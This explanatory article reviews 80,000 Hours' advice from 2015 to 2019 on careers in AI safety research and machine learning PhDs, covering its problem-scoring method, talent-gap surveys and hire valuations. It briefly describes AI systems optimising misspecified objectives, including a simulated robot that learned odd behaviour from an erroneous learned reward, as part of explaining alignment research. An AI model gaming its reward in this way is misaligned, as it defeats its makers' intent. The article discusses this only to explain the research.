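# Effective altruist career advice on machine learning PhDs and AI safety engineering, 2015–2019

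## What was 80,000 Hours, and how did it come to give advice about AI?

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. Its name is a rough count of the hours in a working life, based on 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Between 2015 and 2019 it told graduates with strong technical skills that AI safety research was among the most valuable careers open to them, meaning technical research on making artificial intelligence systems behave as their makers intend. At first it mainly recommended PhDs in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind most recent progress in AI. From 2018 it also recommended that programmers consider engineering jobs on the safety teams of AI labs.

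### Effective altruism and earning to give

80,000 Hours developed within the effective altruism movement. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) describes effective altruism as two linked projects: using evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and then acting on the answer. He tentatively defines good as wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally, and leaves open how much anyone ought to sacrifice. Much of the movement's early effort concerned money, and by 2019 more than 3,500 people had pledged to give away at least a tenth of their income for life. A career is also a resource, and usually the largest one a new graduate has.

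MacAskill and Benjamin Todd were about to graduate from Oxford in 2011 and did not know what to do with their careers. The standard advice for people who wanted to help others was to become a teacher, a doctor or a charity worker, and they doubted that these were the only good options. They presented some early ideas in a lecture that February. Several people in the audience decided to change their plans completely, according to 80,000 Hours, and several asked the two to start an organisation. They founded it in July as High Impact Careers, a name it kept for about a year, according to EA Forum's *80,000 Hours*. It had a full-time team from 2012. Seventeen people settled on the phrase "effective altruism" in December 2011, when they were naming the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that 80,000 Hours was legally part of.

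In its early years, 80,000 Hours was best known for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. The appeal was that one successful donor could pay the salaries of several people working directly on a problem. Writing for 80,000 Hours (2015), MacAskill explained that the team had led with the idea as a marketing strategy, and that he regretted how he had presented it. The idea stuck in people's minds far better than the rest of the advice, and journalists loved the controversy.

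By then the staff had also changed their minds about earning to give itself. MacAskill asked them what share of altruistic graduates from good universities, if open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. Four people answered, with figures between 10% and 20%. MacAskill pointed out that this was only a straw poll, but acknowledged that the organisation used to put the share much higher.

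The main reason for the change was that money had become easier to find than people. Effective altruist organisations were reporting a greater shortage of suitable staff than of funds, which people in the movement called the talent gap. Good Ventures, a foundation sympathetic to the movement, planned to spend most of its billions over the next 30 to 40 years. One of MacAskill's examples was research on developing AI responsibly, which had been "an extremely niche area" a couple of years before and was now receiving millions of dollars from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that advised Good Ventures. MacAskill cautioned that the staff shortage might be temporary, because a field this small could start new activities and absorb much more money.

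### Machine learning, and why some people feared where it led

Normally a programmer tells a computer what to do step by step. That fails when nobody can write down the steps, as with describing what is happening in a video. 80,000 Hours' *Machine Learning PhDs* explains that in machine learning, the programmer instead chooses the rules by which the software learns, and the software then improves with experience. To get a program to recognise stop signs, for example, a programmer can give it thousands of labelled photographs and have it adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. By the mid-2010s, a technique called deep learning, loosely modelled on the brain's networks, had made this approach much more powerful. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London lab DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Chess programs had won years earlier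 by searching efficiently through possible moves, but Go seemed to need something closer to intuition.

The worry about advanced AI starts with what such a system learns to aim at. In the interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), Leike, a research scientist on DeepMind's safety team, described the classic scenario. Someone builds a very powerful AI and gives it an objective that is easy to specify but differs from what people care about. The AI optimises hard for that objective, so its makers don't get what they wanted. This is a nuisance with a weak system, but 80,000 Hours thought that software might eventually become more capable than humans at most tasks, and that a highly intelligent system with the wrong aims could then be catastrophic. *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the argument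 at length.

One of Leike's projects shows the problem on a small scale. He and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI, a lab in San Francisco, wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, but it is hard to write a formula that scores backflips. So they had people watch pairs of short video clips and pick the better attempt. A second program learned to predict those choices and turned its predictions into a score, and the robot learned by trial and error to get a high score. This worked as long as people kept supplying judgements during training. When they stopped, the robot drifted into movements unlike any in the earlier clips. The scoring program scored those movements wrongly but with high confidence, and the robot learned some very odd behaviour. Nothing dangerous happened, and it would take much more argument to show that this kind of failure could lead to a global catastrophe.

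Not everyone accepted that argument. Leike thought the public debate was unhelpfully split between people who wanted to focus on nearer issues, such as self-driving cars and unemployment, and people who cared about the far future and tended to be alarmist about it.

In July 2015 MacAskill called the AI safety field "currently very small", and the safety teams at leading labs were still tiny three years later. Leike said in March 2018 that DeepMind did not yet have many people working on safety. That November Daniel Ziegler, an engineer at OpenAI, said in *PhD or programming* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) that the company's safety team had about six people, with a couple more about to join.

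80,000 Hours published its first career review of AI risk research in 2015. In December of that year, its *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015) noted that many of the people it coached were already interested in doing this research. Some of the demand therefore came before the detailed advice, which makes it harder to tell how much effect the advice had. 80,000 Hours ranked AI as the most pressing problem on its list from 2016, and technical safety research became the largest focus of its work with individuals in 2017.

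### The PhD and the two kinds of research job

A machine learning PhD in the United States usually takes five or six years, with classes in the first two and research after that. In Britain it usually takes four years, all spent on research, though universities there often expect a master's degree first. The degree ends with a dissertation, which may be one long study or a collection of related papers. Students spend most of their time programming, doing mathematics, reading papers and discussing ideas with collaborators.

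Whether someone needed a PhD depended on which job they wanted. A research scientist chooses research questions and leads the work on them. Leike, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent his days reading papers, attending meetings, working out what to tackle next, and talking to research engineers about how the implementation was going. A research engineer builds, runs and debugs the experiments. Ziegler, a research engineer at OpenAI, turned researchers' ideas for training AI systems into working prototypes, then experimented to see which details mattered and how to improve the prototypes.

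Leike said that labs usually required a PhD for research scientists, with exceptions such as people who came through a residency at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. He thought research engineers did not strictly need the degree, but they had to be very good at coding and understand machine learning well enough to follow the research. 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) explains that safety teams had work for engineers because some of their questions could be studied through coding experiments, while others called for abstract mathematics. The two jobs overlapped, since scientists still had to be able to code and engineers were more useful if they had their own views about safety.

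### How the advice reached people

Most readers saw only the website, where a career guide introduced the general ideas and more specialised articles covered particular problems and careers. The organisation also offered a small number of applicants free one-on-one advising, which it called coaching until 2018.

In early 2017, staff stopped giving workshops because advising a few strong candidates seemed to change more careers per hour of staff time. Such candidates applied when a specialist article ended with an offer of help, as the article on AI did. About 3,000 people viewed that article each month, and one or two of them were what 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) calls "great coaching candidates".

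The 80,000 Hours site had 162,640 visitors in September 2017, and 3,042 of them spent at least five minutes on an article about a problem or a career. That month the organisation received 225 applications for coaching, put 43 in its top tier and coached 41 people, or about one for every 4,000 visitors. Most of those it coached already had some involvement in effective altruism.

Successful applicants first wrote out their plans and questions. An adviser then spoke to them on Skype for 30 to 60 minutes, starting with the uncertainties that kept them from making a decision. The adviser then introduced them to people in the field, suggested specific jobs to apply for, and pointed them to sources of funding. Some advisees got further emails or meetings. The team soon could not meet demand. 80,000 Hours' *Annual Review* (2018) reports that about 3,800 people joined the waiting list in 2018 and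 217 received advice.

Also in 2017, staff drew up their first explicit list of priority paths, the types of career they most wanted suitable readers to enter. They based the list on a survey of leaders in the movement, their own analysis of what was holding back work on each problem, and their judgement about where they could most easily help people get in. The team estimated that research as a whole took up only about 5% of its time, although much of the research was hard to separate from the writing.

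The podcast began in 2017. Its interviews often ran two or three hours and suited people who were already interested and wanted detail. Subscribers grew from 4,000 to 15,000 during 2018. A job board, also launched in 2017, listed around ten vacancies at a time. It attracted more than 70,000 views that year, but staff knew of no clear case of anyone changing jobs because of it. After they improved it in 2018, they knew of several placements, including at DeepMind.

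### Money and staff

This was a small operation. At the end of 2017 it had seven full-time core staff and Todd, who ran it. It had spent about $58,000 in 2012 and $283,000 in 2015, the year it passed through Y Combinator, a well-known programme for start-up companies, where Ohanian (2015), in *80,000 Hours (YC S15) Helps Top Graduates Choose Careers That Matter*, introduced it to the technology world. In 2017 it moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and spent $767,000. Even in 2018, with a larger team, it had well under one full-time person's worth of labour going into written articles. Anyone picturing a large research institute behind the career reviews should adjust the picture accordingly. (It has more than 50 full-time staff today.)

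80,000 Hours was funded by a few donors. The five largest supplied 85% of the $2.1 million it set out to raise in the funding round it completed in March 2017. About half of the money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which made its first grant to the organisation that year. The grant was for $1,125,000, and Open Philanthropy (2017) expected it to pay for up to four new junior staff, salary rises of about 30% and more marketing. Open Philanthropy had close ties to both effective altruism and AI safety. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, had been one of the seventeen people involved in naming the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy was also a major donor to AI safety research, the field that 80,000 Hours was advising people to enter.

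Open Philanthropy found some of 80,000 Hours' documents "salesy" and thought they overstated the organisation's influence, but it still judged the work likely to be worth the money. Its list of grants shows a renewal of $510,000 in 2018 and a grant of $4,795,803 in 2019.

### The main documents

The advice on technical AI safety careers is spread over several years and formats. These are the main items, most of them with dates from the topic archive of 80,000 Hours:

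- **August 2016:** *AI safety syllabus*, a guide to what to study before entering the field.
- **June 2017:** *Machine Learning PhDs*, a career review by Richard Batty.
- **16 March 2018:** the podcast interview with Jan Leike about becoming a safety researcher.
- **August 2018:** the published list of priority paths, with technical AI safety research among them.
- **November 2018:** the podcast interview with Daniel Ziegler and Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain, on 2 November, and the written guide to engineering jobs that Olsson prepared to go with it.

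## Why did it rank AI safety research among the best careers?

80,000 Hours thought that a year's work on one problem could help far more people than a year's work on another, so the choice of problem might matter more than anything else in a career. It therefore compared problems first, and put AI at the top. It then concluded that AI safety work was short of researchers, not money. It recommended technical safety research because of those two conclusions and its judgement about which jobs its readers could get.

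### How it compared problems

The method started at Open Philanthropy, and 80,000 Hours developed it with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains that the aim is to estimate how much good one more person would do by working on a problem. That is hard to estimate directly, so the method splits it into three parts:

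- Scale is how much better the world would be if someone solved the whole problem.
- Solvability is the share of the remaining problem that people would solve if they doubled the effort going into it.
- Neglectedness is how little money or labour already goes into it.

If 100 people work on a problem and another 100 would solve 1% of it, one extra person would solve about 0.01% of it. The good that person does is this share multiplied by the scale of the problem.

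These quantities vary enormously. For instance, the world spent about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on tackling factory farming. So the method scores each quantity on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much. Adding the scores is then equivalent to multiplying the quantities, because log(ABC) = log A + log B + log C.

80,000 Hours revised parts of the method in February 2017. It had previously rated solvability qualitatively, but now defined it by what doubling the resources would achieve. It also changed neglectedness to count only resources that people meant to spend on the problem. Under that definition, an engineer who makes a company's software more reliable for commercial reasons does not count as a resource for AI safety.

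### AI's score

80,000 Hours announced the first version of its AI profile in *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*. That version put total funding for AI safety research at well under $10 million a year. The scores below come from the next version, Wiblin's *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (2017).

| Factor | Estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|
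| Scale | 1–10% risk of a serious catastrophe from AI within 100 years | 15 out of 16 |
| Neglectedness | About $10 million of funding a year | 8 out of 12 |
| Solvability | Doubling the effort would cut the risk by around 1% | 4 out of 8 |

The scores add up to 27 out of 36, and they can be converted back into an estimate of how much each extra person would reduce the risk of extinction. A scale score of 16 means cutting that risk by 10 percentage points and a score of 14 means cutting it by 1, so a score of 15 means cutting it by roughly 3. A neglectedness score of 8 means $10 million a year or 100 full-time staff. Another 100 people would therefore remove 1% of a 3% risk, or 0.03 percentage points, so each person would remove about 0.0003 percentage points, or three chances in a million.

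If the catastrophe would kill all 7.5 billion people then alive, three in a million works out at more than 20,000 lives on average for each extra researcher, not counting anyone born later. 80,000 Hours warned readers not to put weight on absolute figures like this one and used the scores only to compare problems.

According to *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, AI scored more than six points above health in developing countries, which came last on the 2016 list of ten areas. That gap implied that AI was over a thousand times more promising. 80,000 Hours was reasonably confident in gaps of four points or more and treated gaps of up to three as close calls. It did not believe the real differences were as large as its scores implied, partly because a very high score might be a mistake.

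Much of AI's lead over global health came from neglectedness, since a problem that receives $10 million a year scores 8 points on that factor and one that receives $100 billion scores none. Its lead over factory farming came from scale. OmariZi asked why factory farming ranked lower in *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. 80,000 Hours replied that the two problems scored similarly on the other factors. It rated the scale of AI as 100 to 1,000 times larger, mainly because AI might cause extinction or otherwise affect the very long term.

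### How well the ranking holds up

The neglectedness score was the best supported. Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working directly on the problem, and that spending on it would reach $9 million in 2017, up from $3 million in 2015. People were spending over 100 times as much on making AI more powerful. These figures are rough, but they are precise enough for the scale, since an error of a factor of three changes the score by one point.

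The scale score is much more of a guess. Wiblin cited a survey of the 100 most-cited living computer scientists, of whom 29 replied. More than half of those who replied thought there was a better than even chance that by 2050 machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. This is some evidence that powerful AI was coming (from a small and possibly unrepresentative group), but the survey didn't measure how likely such AI was to cause a catastrophe. For that, 80,000 Hours relied on the arguments about badly specified goals and on the growing number of experts who found them worrying.

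Wiblin named several people who disagreed. The economist Robin Hanson expected machines to overtake humans at every task, but so gradually, and with control spread so widely, that no single actor could do global damage. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning academic, doubted that anyone could make meaningful predictions so far ahead. Holden Karnofsky had argued in 2012 that people could build AI as a passive tool rather than an agent with aims of its own, though he later changed his mind and came to represent one of the field's largest funders. Wiblin replied that preparing for a risk doesn't require certainty, just as people buy fire insurance without being certain their house will burn down.

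I think the arithmetic is on his side here, up to a point.

A reader who thought the risk was ten times lower would subtract two points from the score, and one who thought it was a thousand times lower would subtract six. A reader could therefore be quite sceptical about AI and still rank it well ahead of the problems at the bottom of the list.

The argument is easier to dispute on values. In the scoring system, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point earns 14 points, the same as eliminating extreme poverty. 80,000 Hours scored them equally because it cared most about effects on future generations, and it called such trade-offs "extremely uncertain". In a 2017 survey of 1,450 people who identified at least loosely with effective altruism, however, 41% named poverty reduction as their top priority.

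The solvability score is the least certain of the three. 80,000 Hours said solvability was usually the hardest factor to score, and Wiblin acknowledged that nobody knew how fast progress would be. AI's score would fall by four points if doubling the effort removed only 0.01% of the risk. One objection was that AI might be so far off that it would work quite differently from current systems, making early research obsolete. Wiblin replied that, according to surveys, there was perhaps a 10% chance of human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, and that the solution might need several insights that had to come one after another.

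Half a solution to AI safety might be worth very little, so it is also hard to treat safety as a problem people can solve 1% at a time. The method handles this by averaging, so a 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as certainly solving a tenth of it. That is reasonable in principle, but it makes the score of 4 a guess about the odds of a breakthrough.

So the ranking still supports taking AI very seriously, at least for people who give future generations a lot of weight, but the thousandfold multiple doesn't hold up, and 80,000 Hours never fully believed it. The field has also become less neglected. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000, which would lower AI's score by two points on the old scale. 80,000 Hours still ranks the risks from advanced AI highest,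 and says AI has advanced faster than it expected.

### Why people rather than money

80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) argued that people in the movement were paying too much attention to money. Wiblin's profile applied the point to AI, saying that few people could do the technical research and that there was "a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers". If the field had needed donations more than staff, a good programmer would have done better to earn to give.

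Much of the wider evidence came from surveys of the movement's own organisations. 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017) reports that 10 of the 16 organisations surveyed in August 2016 wanted to hire generalist researchers. For *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017), 80,000 Hours staff questioned 38 people, mostly at a gathering of the movement's leaders in Oakland, California, in August 2017. They returned to the same event in June 2018 for *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), which had 37 respondents.

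In both years the leaders reported more trouble finding people than finding money. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated their organisations' talent shortage 2.5 and funding shortage 1.2 in 2017, and 2.8 and 1.5 in 2018. The 2017 survey also asked how much more good each organisation could do over three years with twice the money, or with twice as many applicants of the same quality. The median answers were 28% for money and 40% for applicants. These answers also suggest that talent was the greater need, though the organisations could still use more donations.

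Machine learning and AI expertise was among the skills that leaders most often said the movement as a whole would need. Fourteen people picked it in 2017 and 19 in 2018, when only government and policy expertise (23) and operations (21) got more votes. Software development got no votes in 2017 and two in 2018. Nobody in either year picked people who were "extremely enthusiastic about working on x-risk", meaning threats to humanity's survival.

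80,000 Hours said that similar results in 2018 made it more confident in the 2017 survey. The 2018 results should add only a little confidence, because the second survey drew on the same annual event and staff emailed the previous year's participants to fill gaps. Surveying much the same group twice shows that its opinions are stable, but not that they are correct.

### From the problem to the priority paths

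In his profile, Wiblin put technical research first among the ways to help, arguing that someone would ultimately have to find a technical solution. His example was Paul Christiano, an outstanding mathematics student who moved to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, wrote about it independently, and then got a job at OpenAI. Wiblin also recommended research on strategy and policy, but warned that it was easy to do more harm than good there, for instance by encouraging an arms race. People without the mathematics could take operational and support jobs.

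In its 2017 list of priority paths, 80,000 Hours went beyond technical research and added jobs it had previously paid less attention to: AI policy and strategy, work on the risks of engineered or natural pandemics, expertise on China, and research on the psychology of decision-making.

One criterion for that list was how easily staff could help people get in, so it was never purely a ranking of how much good each job did. AI safety had an advantage on this criterion because 80,000 Hours had a reading list, contacts in the field and a steady flow of interested readers. The leaders whose views went into the list were also often employers with vacancies to fill.

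The published version came in August 2018, in *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research*. 80,000 Hours told the EA Forum that the article was one of the most important things it would publish that year, if not the most important. It explained how to draw up a shortlist of careers, then described five broad categories, meant to include at least one good option for almost any graduate, and ten narrower priority paths.

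AI safety research was one of the ten. Others included AI policy, operations management at top organisations, and global priorities research, the academic study of how to do the most good. 80,000 Hours thought these paths could let the right person do an exceptional amount of good, but it called them "extremely competitive" and recommended testing them if there was a chance of a good fit. Personal fit could also outweigh much of the difference in ranking between problems, because the scoring method added up to four points, a factor of 100, for someone exceptionally well suited to a problem.

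### What was a hire worth?

In its 2017 survey, 80,000 Hours asked leaders to put a monetary value on their own staff. It asked them to imagine that a typical recent hire had been unavailable, to them or to anyone else, for a further three years, and to say how much money they would have needed that day to make up for the loss.

| Type of hire | Average | Average without one outlier | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
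| Senior | $7.6 million | $3.6 million | $1.0 million |
| Junior | $1.2 million | not given | $250,000 |

One answer more than doubled the average for senior staff, so the median better reflects what a typical respondent thought. Even the medians are high, since few graduates could donate $250,000 over three years. 80,000 Hours concluded that many of these employees were having much more impact than they could by earning to give. The 2018 answers were similar, usually over $1 million for the right senior person and several hundred thousand dollars for a junior one.

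80,000 Hours acknowledged that the figures were rough. It said many respondents had probably given a gut reaction, and several had answered one of the trickier questions backwards.

Measuring an employee's value in money also causes problems. A leader who says an employee is worth $1 million is comparing that employee with an extra $1 million for the organisation. If the organisation already has plenty of money, the extra million may not achieve much, and the figure will then be high even if the employee is only fairly useful. 80,000 Hours recognised part of this problem, acknowledging that the figures measured a hire's value in donations to top charities only if these organisations were among the best places to donate.

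We can also learn little from the figures about AI safety researchers in particular. In 2017 the list of respondents' organisations included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety nonprofit in Berkeley, but neither DeepMind nor OpenAI. In 2018 one of the 37 respondents came from DeepMind and one from OpenAI. Most of the others, including three from 80,000 Hours itself, worked for charities, grant-makers and research institutes within the movement.

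### If people were so valuable, why did so many get turned away?

Readers soon noticed that the numbers seemed inconsistent with how the organisations behaved. As 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value...* explains, an employer that values a junior employee at several hundred thousand dollars ought to be hiring as fast as it can, yet these organisations were growing slowly, with roughly 30 to 50 hires between them over the previous year, and were rejecting applicants who looked qualified. In October 2018 a commenter on *Survey of EA org leaders*, the forum thread about that year's results, called this the "EA talent paradox".

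*Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research* responds to a job seeker who had heard about "talent gaps" and assumed that any generally capable person could get a job at an effective altruist organisation fairly easily.

The 2017 survey question was about people whom the organisation had already chosen and trained, so 80,000 Hours warned at the time that the answers overestimated the value of the next hire, unless that person could start being useful straight away. In 2018 it added that the jobs usually needed a rare combination of skills. An employer can place a very high value on the person it hired and still see little benefit in hiring the runner-up.

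80,000 Hours also changed how it talked about talent gaps. In November it published *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (2018), which admitted that the growing confusion was "partly our fault". It explained that problems were short of particular skills, rarely of talent in general, and that even very able people with other skills would not fill the gap. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a note to the 2015 article and both surveys, warning that they might mislead people who hadn't read this clarification.

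Another part of the answer was staff time, which 80,000 Hours acknowledged that its surveys had neglected. The people who select, train and manage new recruits are usually senior colleagues with other valuable work to do. If the 2017 medians are accurate and a junior recruit takes up a tenth of a senior person's time for three years, that time costs $100,000 of the recruit's $250,000 value, not counting the hours spent on interviews. With a weaker recruit or a busier manager, the gain could disappear.

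This explanation resolves most of the paradox, but it also weakens the original claim. If managers' time limits growth, sending more applicants does much less good than the valuations imply. The argument has continued in much the same form. The manager of 80,000 Hours' job board wrote in a forum reply to Nicolae that a field can need more people even if its organisations lack the management capacity to absorb them.

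The claim that money was relatively plentiful did better. *Is effective altruism growing*, a 2021 estimate, put the funds committed to the movement at around $46 billion, of which donors were giving away just over 1% a year, and found that money had become even more abundant relative to people than in 2015. (Part of that was the paper wealth of the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.)

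For AI safety, the claim was defensible only in a narrow form. The field had money but was short of people who could already do machine learning research, rather than bright graduates who still had to learn it. A safety team as small as OpenAI's could not have trained many beginners, so it was important for others, such as universities, to train them.

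## What did it say about machine learning PhDs?

By the middle of 2017, 80,000 Hours was telling people with a quantitative background that machine learning was one of the best PhDs they could do if they wanted to have a positive impact. In December 2015, its summary of its first review of AI careers hadn't mentioned machine learning.

### How machine learning came to the front

For the 2015 review, 80,000 Hours staff spoke to leading academics, managers at AI companies and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They wanted to give practical guidance to people who had already decided to help, and left the question of whether AI was the right problem to work on to Bostrom and others. They divided the field into strategy, forecasting and technical research, and saw room in it for economists, philosophers and historians as well as computer scientists and mathematicians.

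Everyone needed to care strongly about the issue, like doing research and enjoy thinking about philosophical questions. For technical work, people also had to be able to do well in a highly ranked PhD or master's programme in computer science or mathematics. A PhD was the natural next step, though some people could skip it. Staff warned that the field was a professional risk because other academics did not yet respect it much, but thought anyone who left could find good work in the technology industry.

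Andrew Critch, a mathematician at MIRI, gave advice in 2015 that also had little to do with machine learning. Friends in effective altruism often told him that graduate school was a waste of time and that it was better to teach yourself. He replied in *Deliberate Grad School* that a PhD could be very productive for self-driven people who used it to gain skills and contacts. He recommended mathematics, statistics, philosophy and theoretical computer science, because students in those fields had a lot of free time after passing their qualifying exams, unlike students in laboratory sciences such as biology. He said students who couldn't write a thesis on AI safety could pick a more popular related topic and learn about safety on the side.

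Critch had used his spare time to co-found the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. He also suggested teaching undergraduates, organising seminars and going to talks in other departments. He thought he might have done more valuable work during his PhD if he had decided in advance not to aim for a typical academic job.

One commenter on *Deliberate Grad School* on the forum LessWrong wrote that they had never seen anyone in a rigorous programme who had much free time and could pass the exams without studying a lot. Critch relied mostly on his own experience, and he was probably not typical, since he started an organisation during his mathematics PhD.

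Machine learning became much more prominent in August 2016, when 80,000 Hours published a reading list and study guide by Jan Leike, with comments from several other researchers. Leike (2016), in *AI safety syllabus*, addressed undergraduates in mathematics and computer science, as well as people from other fields who were thinking of moving into AI safety. He listed these core subjects:

- machine learning and the statistics behind it
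- reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward
- deep learning
- older approaches to AI, such as logic and planning
- game theory, for situations with several agents
- philosophy, where the discussion of AI safety began

He recommended the first 12 chapters of a standard textbook for deep learning and 17 chapters of another for the older approaches. He put formal logic, the theory of computation and methods for proving software correct in a separate group of "more remotely related" areas.

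Leike thought a PhD was "generally an excellent idea" and should be in machine learning, reinforcement learning, statistics or another subject related to AI. He told students to become experts in that subject first and move to safety once they felt comfortable, perhaps in the last year or two. Critch, by contrast, valued a PhD largely for the free time and cared less about its subject.

(80,000 Hours has edited the syllabus since. It now recommends a bibliography from a Berkeley research centre instead of Leike's list, and in April 2024 it added a note pointing readers to newer courses. A passage on the "Google AI residency", a year of training in deep learning, is probably another addition, because Leike was still calling it the Google Brain Residency in 2018.)

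There were good reasons for the change. MIRI, which had mostly done mathematical work, started a project in 2016 on the safety of systems like those that existed then. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* justifies this work on the grounds that future AI might plausibly have a lot in common with current machine learning. Leike did a fairly theoretical PhD and then went to the Future of Humanity Institute to do more theory, but came to think that experiments were more valuable because few people had tried them and they made progress easier.

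Universities were also becoming more welcoming to PhD students who wanted to work on AI alignment, meaning getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. In *Interested in AI Alignment?*, Critch offered to find a supportive adviser for anyone who got into a Berkeley PhD in computer science, mathematics, logic or statistics. He couldn't have promised that two years earlier, because few senior academics would take on a student to work on alignment. He was writing while the Center for Human-Compatible AI was "just forming" at Berkeley, so probably in 2016, the year of a $5,555,550 grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016). He still considered mathematics and logic good routes.

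The shift came partly from splitting up the advice. 80,000 Hours published a separate guide to AI policy and strategy in 2017, written by Miles Brundage, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. It covered the work that had been open to economists and historians in the 2015 advice, so technical research could look more like a branch of machine learning.

### The case for the degree in 2017

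80,000 Hours published Richard Batty's review, *Machine Learning PhDs*, on 19 June 2017, labelled as resting on "a shallow investigation". Batty had talked to several people with PhDs in the field, including research scientists at DeepMind and the co-founder of a robotics start-up, and to students in top departments. He also drew heavily on a professor's online guide to computer science PhDs. These sources were reasonable for finding out how admissions work but weaker for judging whether the degree is worth doing, since the people he listed had either finished it or were still enrolled.

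Batty gave five reasons for doing the degree:

1. Students would learn about what might be the most important technology of the next decade, which relatively few people understood.
2. They could work on AI safety or AI policy afterwards.
3. They could apply machine learning to other social problems.
4. They would have well-paid jobs to fall back on.
5. The work was intellectually interesting, and students had a lot of freedom over what they did and when.

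The second reason mattered most. Batty thought working on AI would be the best option for people with the degree, unless they already had a lot of experience with another pressing problem or disagreed with 80,000 Hours about AI. The degree would give them technical knowledge and credibility for policy work.

Batty's examples for the third reason included a system built by Johns Hopkins University researchers that could identify patients at high risk of septic shock hours before standard screening did. Others were using satellite images to find villages that should receive cash transfers, or predicting which plant proteins would make the best meat substitutes. Batty pointed out that graduates would also have to learn about the problem itself, for example by working at a company trying to solve it.

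To show how much companies wanted these skills, he noted that companies buying AI start-ups mainly for their staff had paid a median of about $2.5 million per employee. The figure came from only 11 purchases of small companies. Investors and founders take much of the money in these deals, so the figure is a poor guide to what a new PhD could earn.

### The salary as a fallback

Batty's figures for ordinary jobs are more useful. They show the total compensation of machine learning engineers in June 2017 and came from Paysa, a website that collected pay data.

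| Position in the pay range | Total compensation |
|---|---|
| 90th percentile | $240,000 |
| 75th percentile | $192,000 |
| Median | $150,000 |
| 25th percentile | $117,000 |

Some of these engineers had only a bachelor's or master's degree, so he expected people with PhDs to earn towards the top of the range. He also warned that salaries could fall because so many people wanted to enter the field.

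With that income, a graduate could earn to give, but Batty thought that working directly on AI or another important problem would probably do more good. He suggested earning to give only as a temporary or backup option. He gave no calculation for this ranking, which depended on the talent gap in AI safety. Leike told Wiblin and Harris in 2018 that this gap was so much larger than the funding gap that he "wouldn't really worry about putting more money into this area".

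In 2017, movement leaders valued a junior hire at a median of $250,000 over three years. An engineer on the median salary would earn $450,000 in that time and, roughly speaking, would have to donate more than half of it, before tax, to match the hire. An engineer at the 90th percentile would have to donate about 35%. Batty also mentioned quantitative hedge funds, and 80,000 Hours estimated elsewhere that junior hedge fund traders typically earned between $300,000 and $3 million a year. So direct work looks clearly better for a typical engineer who could get a safety job, but not for the highest earners, even if those leaders valued their staff correctly.

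According to Batty's own review, a master's degree was enough for most non-research jobs in industry, including at Google, and a PhD probably wasn't worth the time for those jobs. The high salaries therefore weren't much of a reason to start a PhD, though they made the degree less risky for someone who already wanted to be a researcher.

### The downsides

Batty described the PhD as a notorious psychological struggle. Students often feel isolated and find it hard to adapt to so little direction. He quoted the professor's guide, in which most students compare graduate school to a roller-coaster.

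Students also spend those four to six years on relatively low pay. Batty thought that people who dropped out lost most of the value of a PhD, which made it riskier than options whose benefits came sooner. Leike was less worried about dropping out. He pointed out that students in the United States could leave with a master's after about two years, and that top industry labs had hired some people halfway through their PhDs.

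Batty's third worry was that the field might become much more competitive. About 700 students had recently signed up for MIT's introductory machine learning course, too many for the lecture room, and the professor set preliminary homework to encourage some to leave. The number of jobs might also shrink if progress was slower than people expected.

80,000 Hours later softened the point about time. The review now adds that some people may be able to skip the PhD and get a less senior job within a year, and cites Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler, who dropped out and became machine learning engineers. Their interview came out in November 2018, so this passage can't have been in the original review. A note on reinforcement learning cites a web page saved in August 2017, so it was probably added later too. The salary figures and most of the other sources date from June 2017 or earlier, which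 suggests that the main argument is original.

Batty left out the possibility that training more machine learning researchers would speed up AI and make it more dangerous. A reader raised this when 80,000 Hours announced a batch of articles on the EA Forum. Another commenter replied that one extra AI researcher would barely affect the pace of AI, while one extra safety researcher would matter a lot because that field was much smaller. This is a good answer for people who end up in safety, but not for those who take the fallback.

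### Getting in, and finding out whether to try

Applicants needed strong quantitative skills. At a minimum, they should have studied probability and statistics, multivariable calculus and linear algebra, usually as part of a degree in a subject such as computer science, mathematics, engineering or physics. 80,000 Hours reported that admission otherwise depended almost entirely on showing that they could do good research.

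The best evidence was research the applicant had already done, for instance with an academic at their university or in a paid summer position. Ideally they would have one or two publications before finishing their degree. A finished but unpublished paper was still useful, and Batty told students to delay graduating until they had one. Applicants also needed strong letters of recommendation, preferably from people the admissions panel knew, that praised their research potential and not just their performance in class. Next came a personal statement about their research, and proof that they could program.

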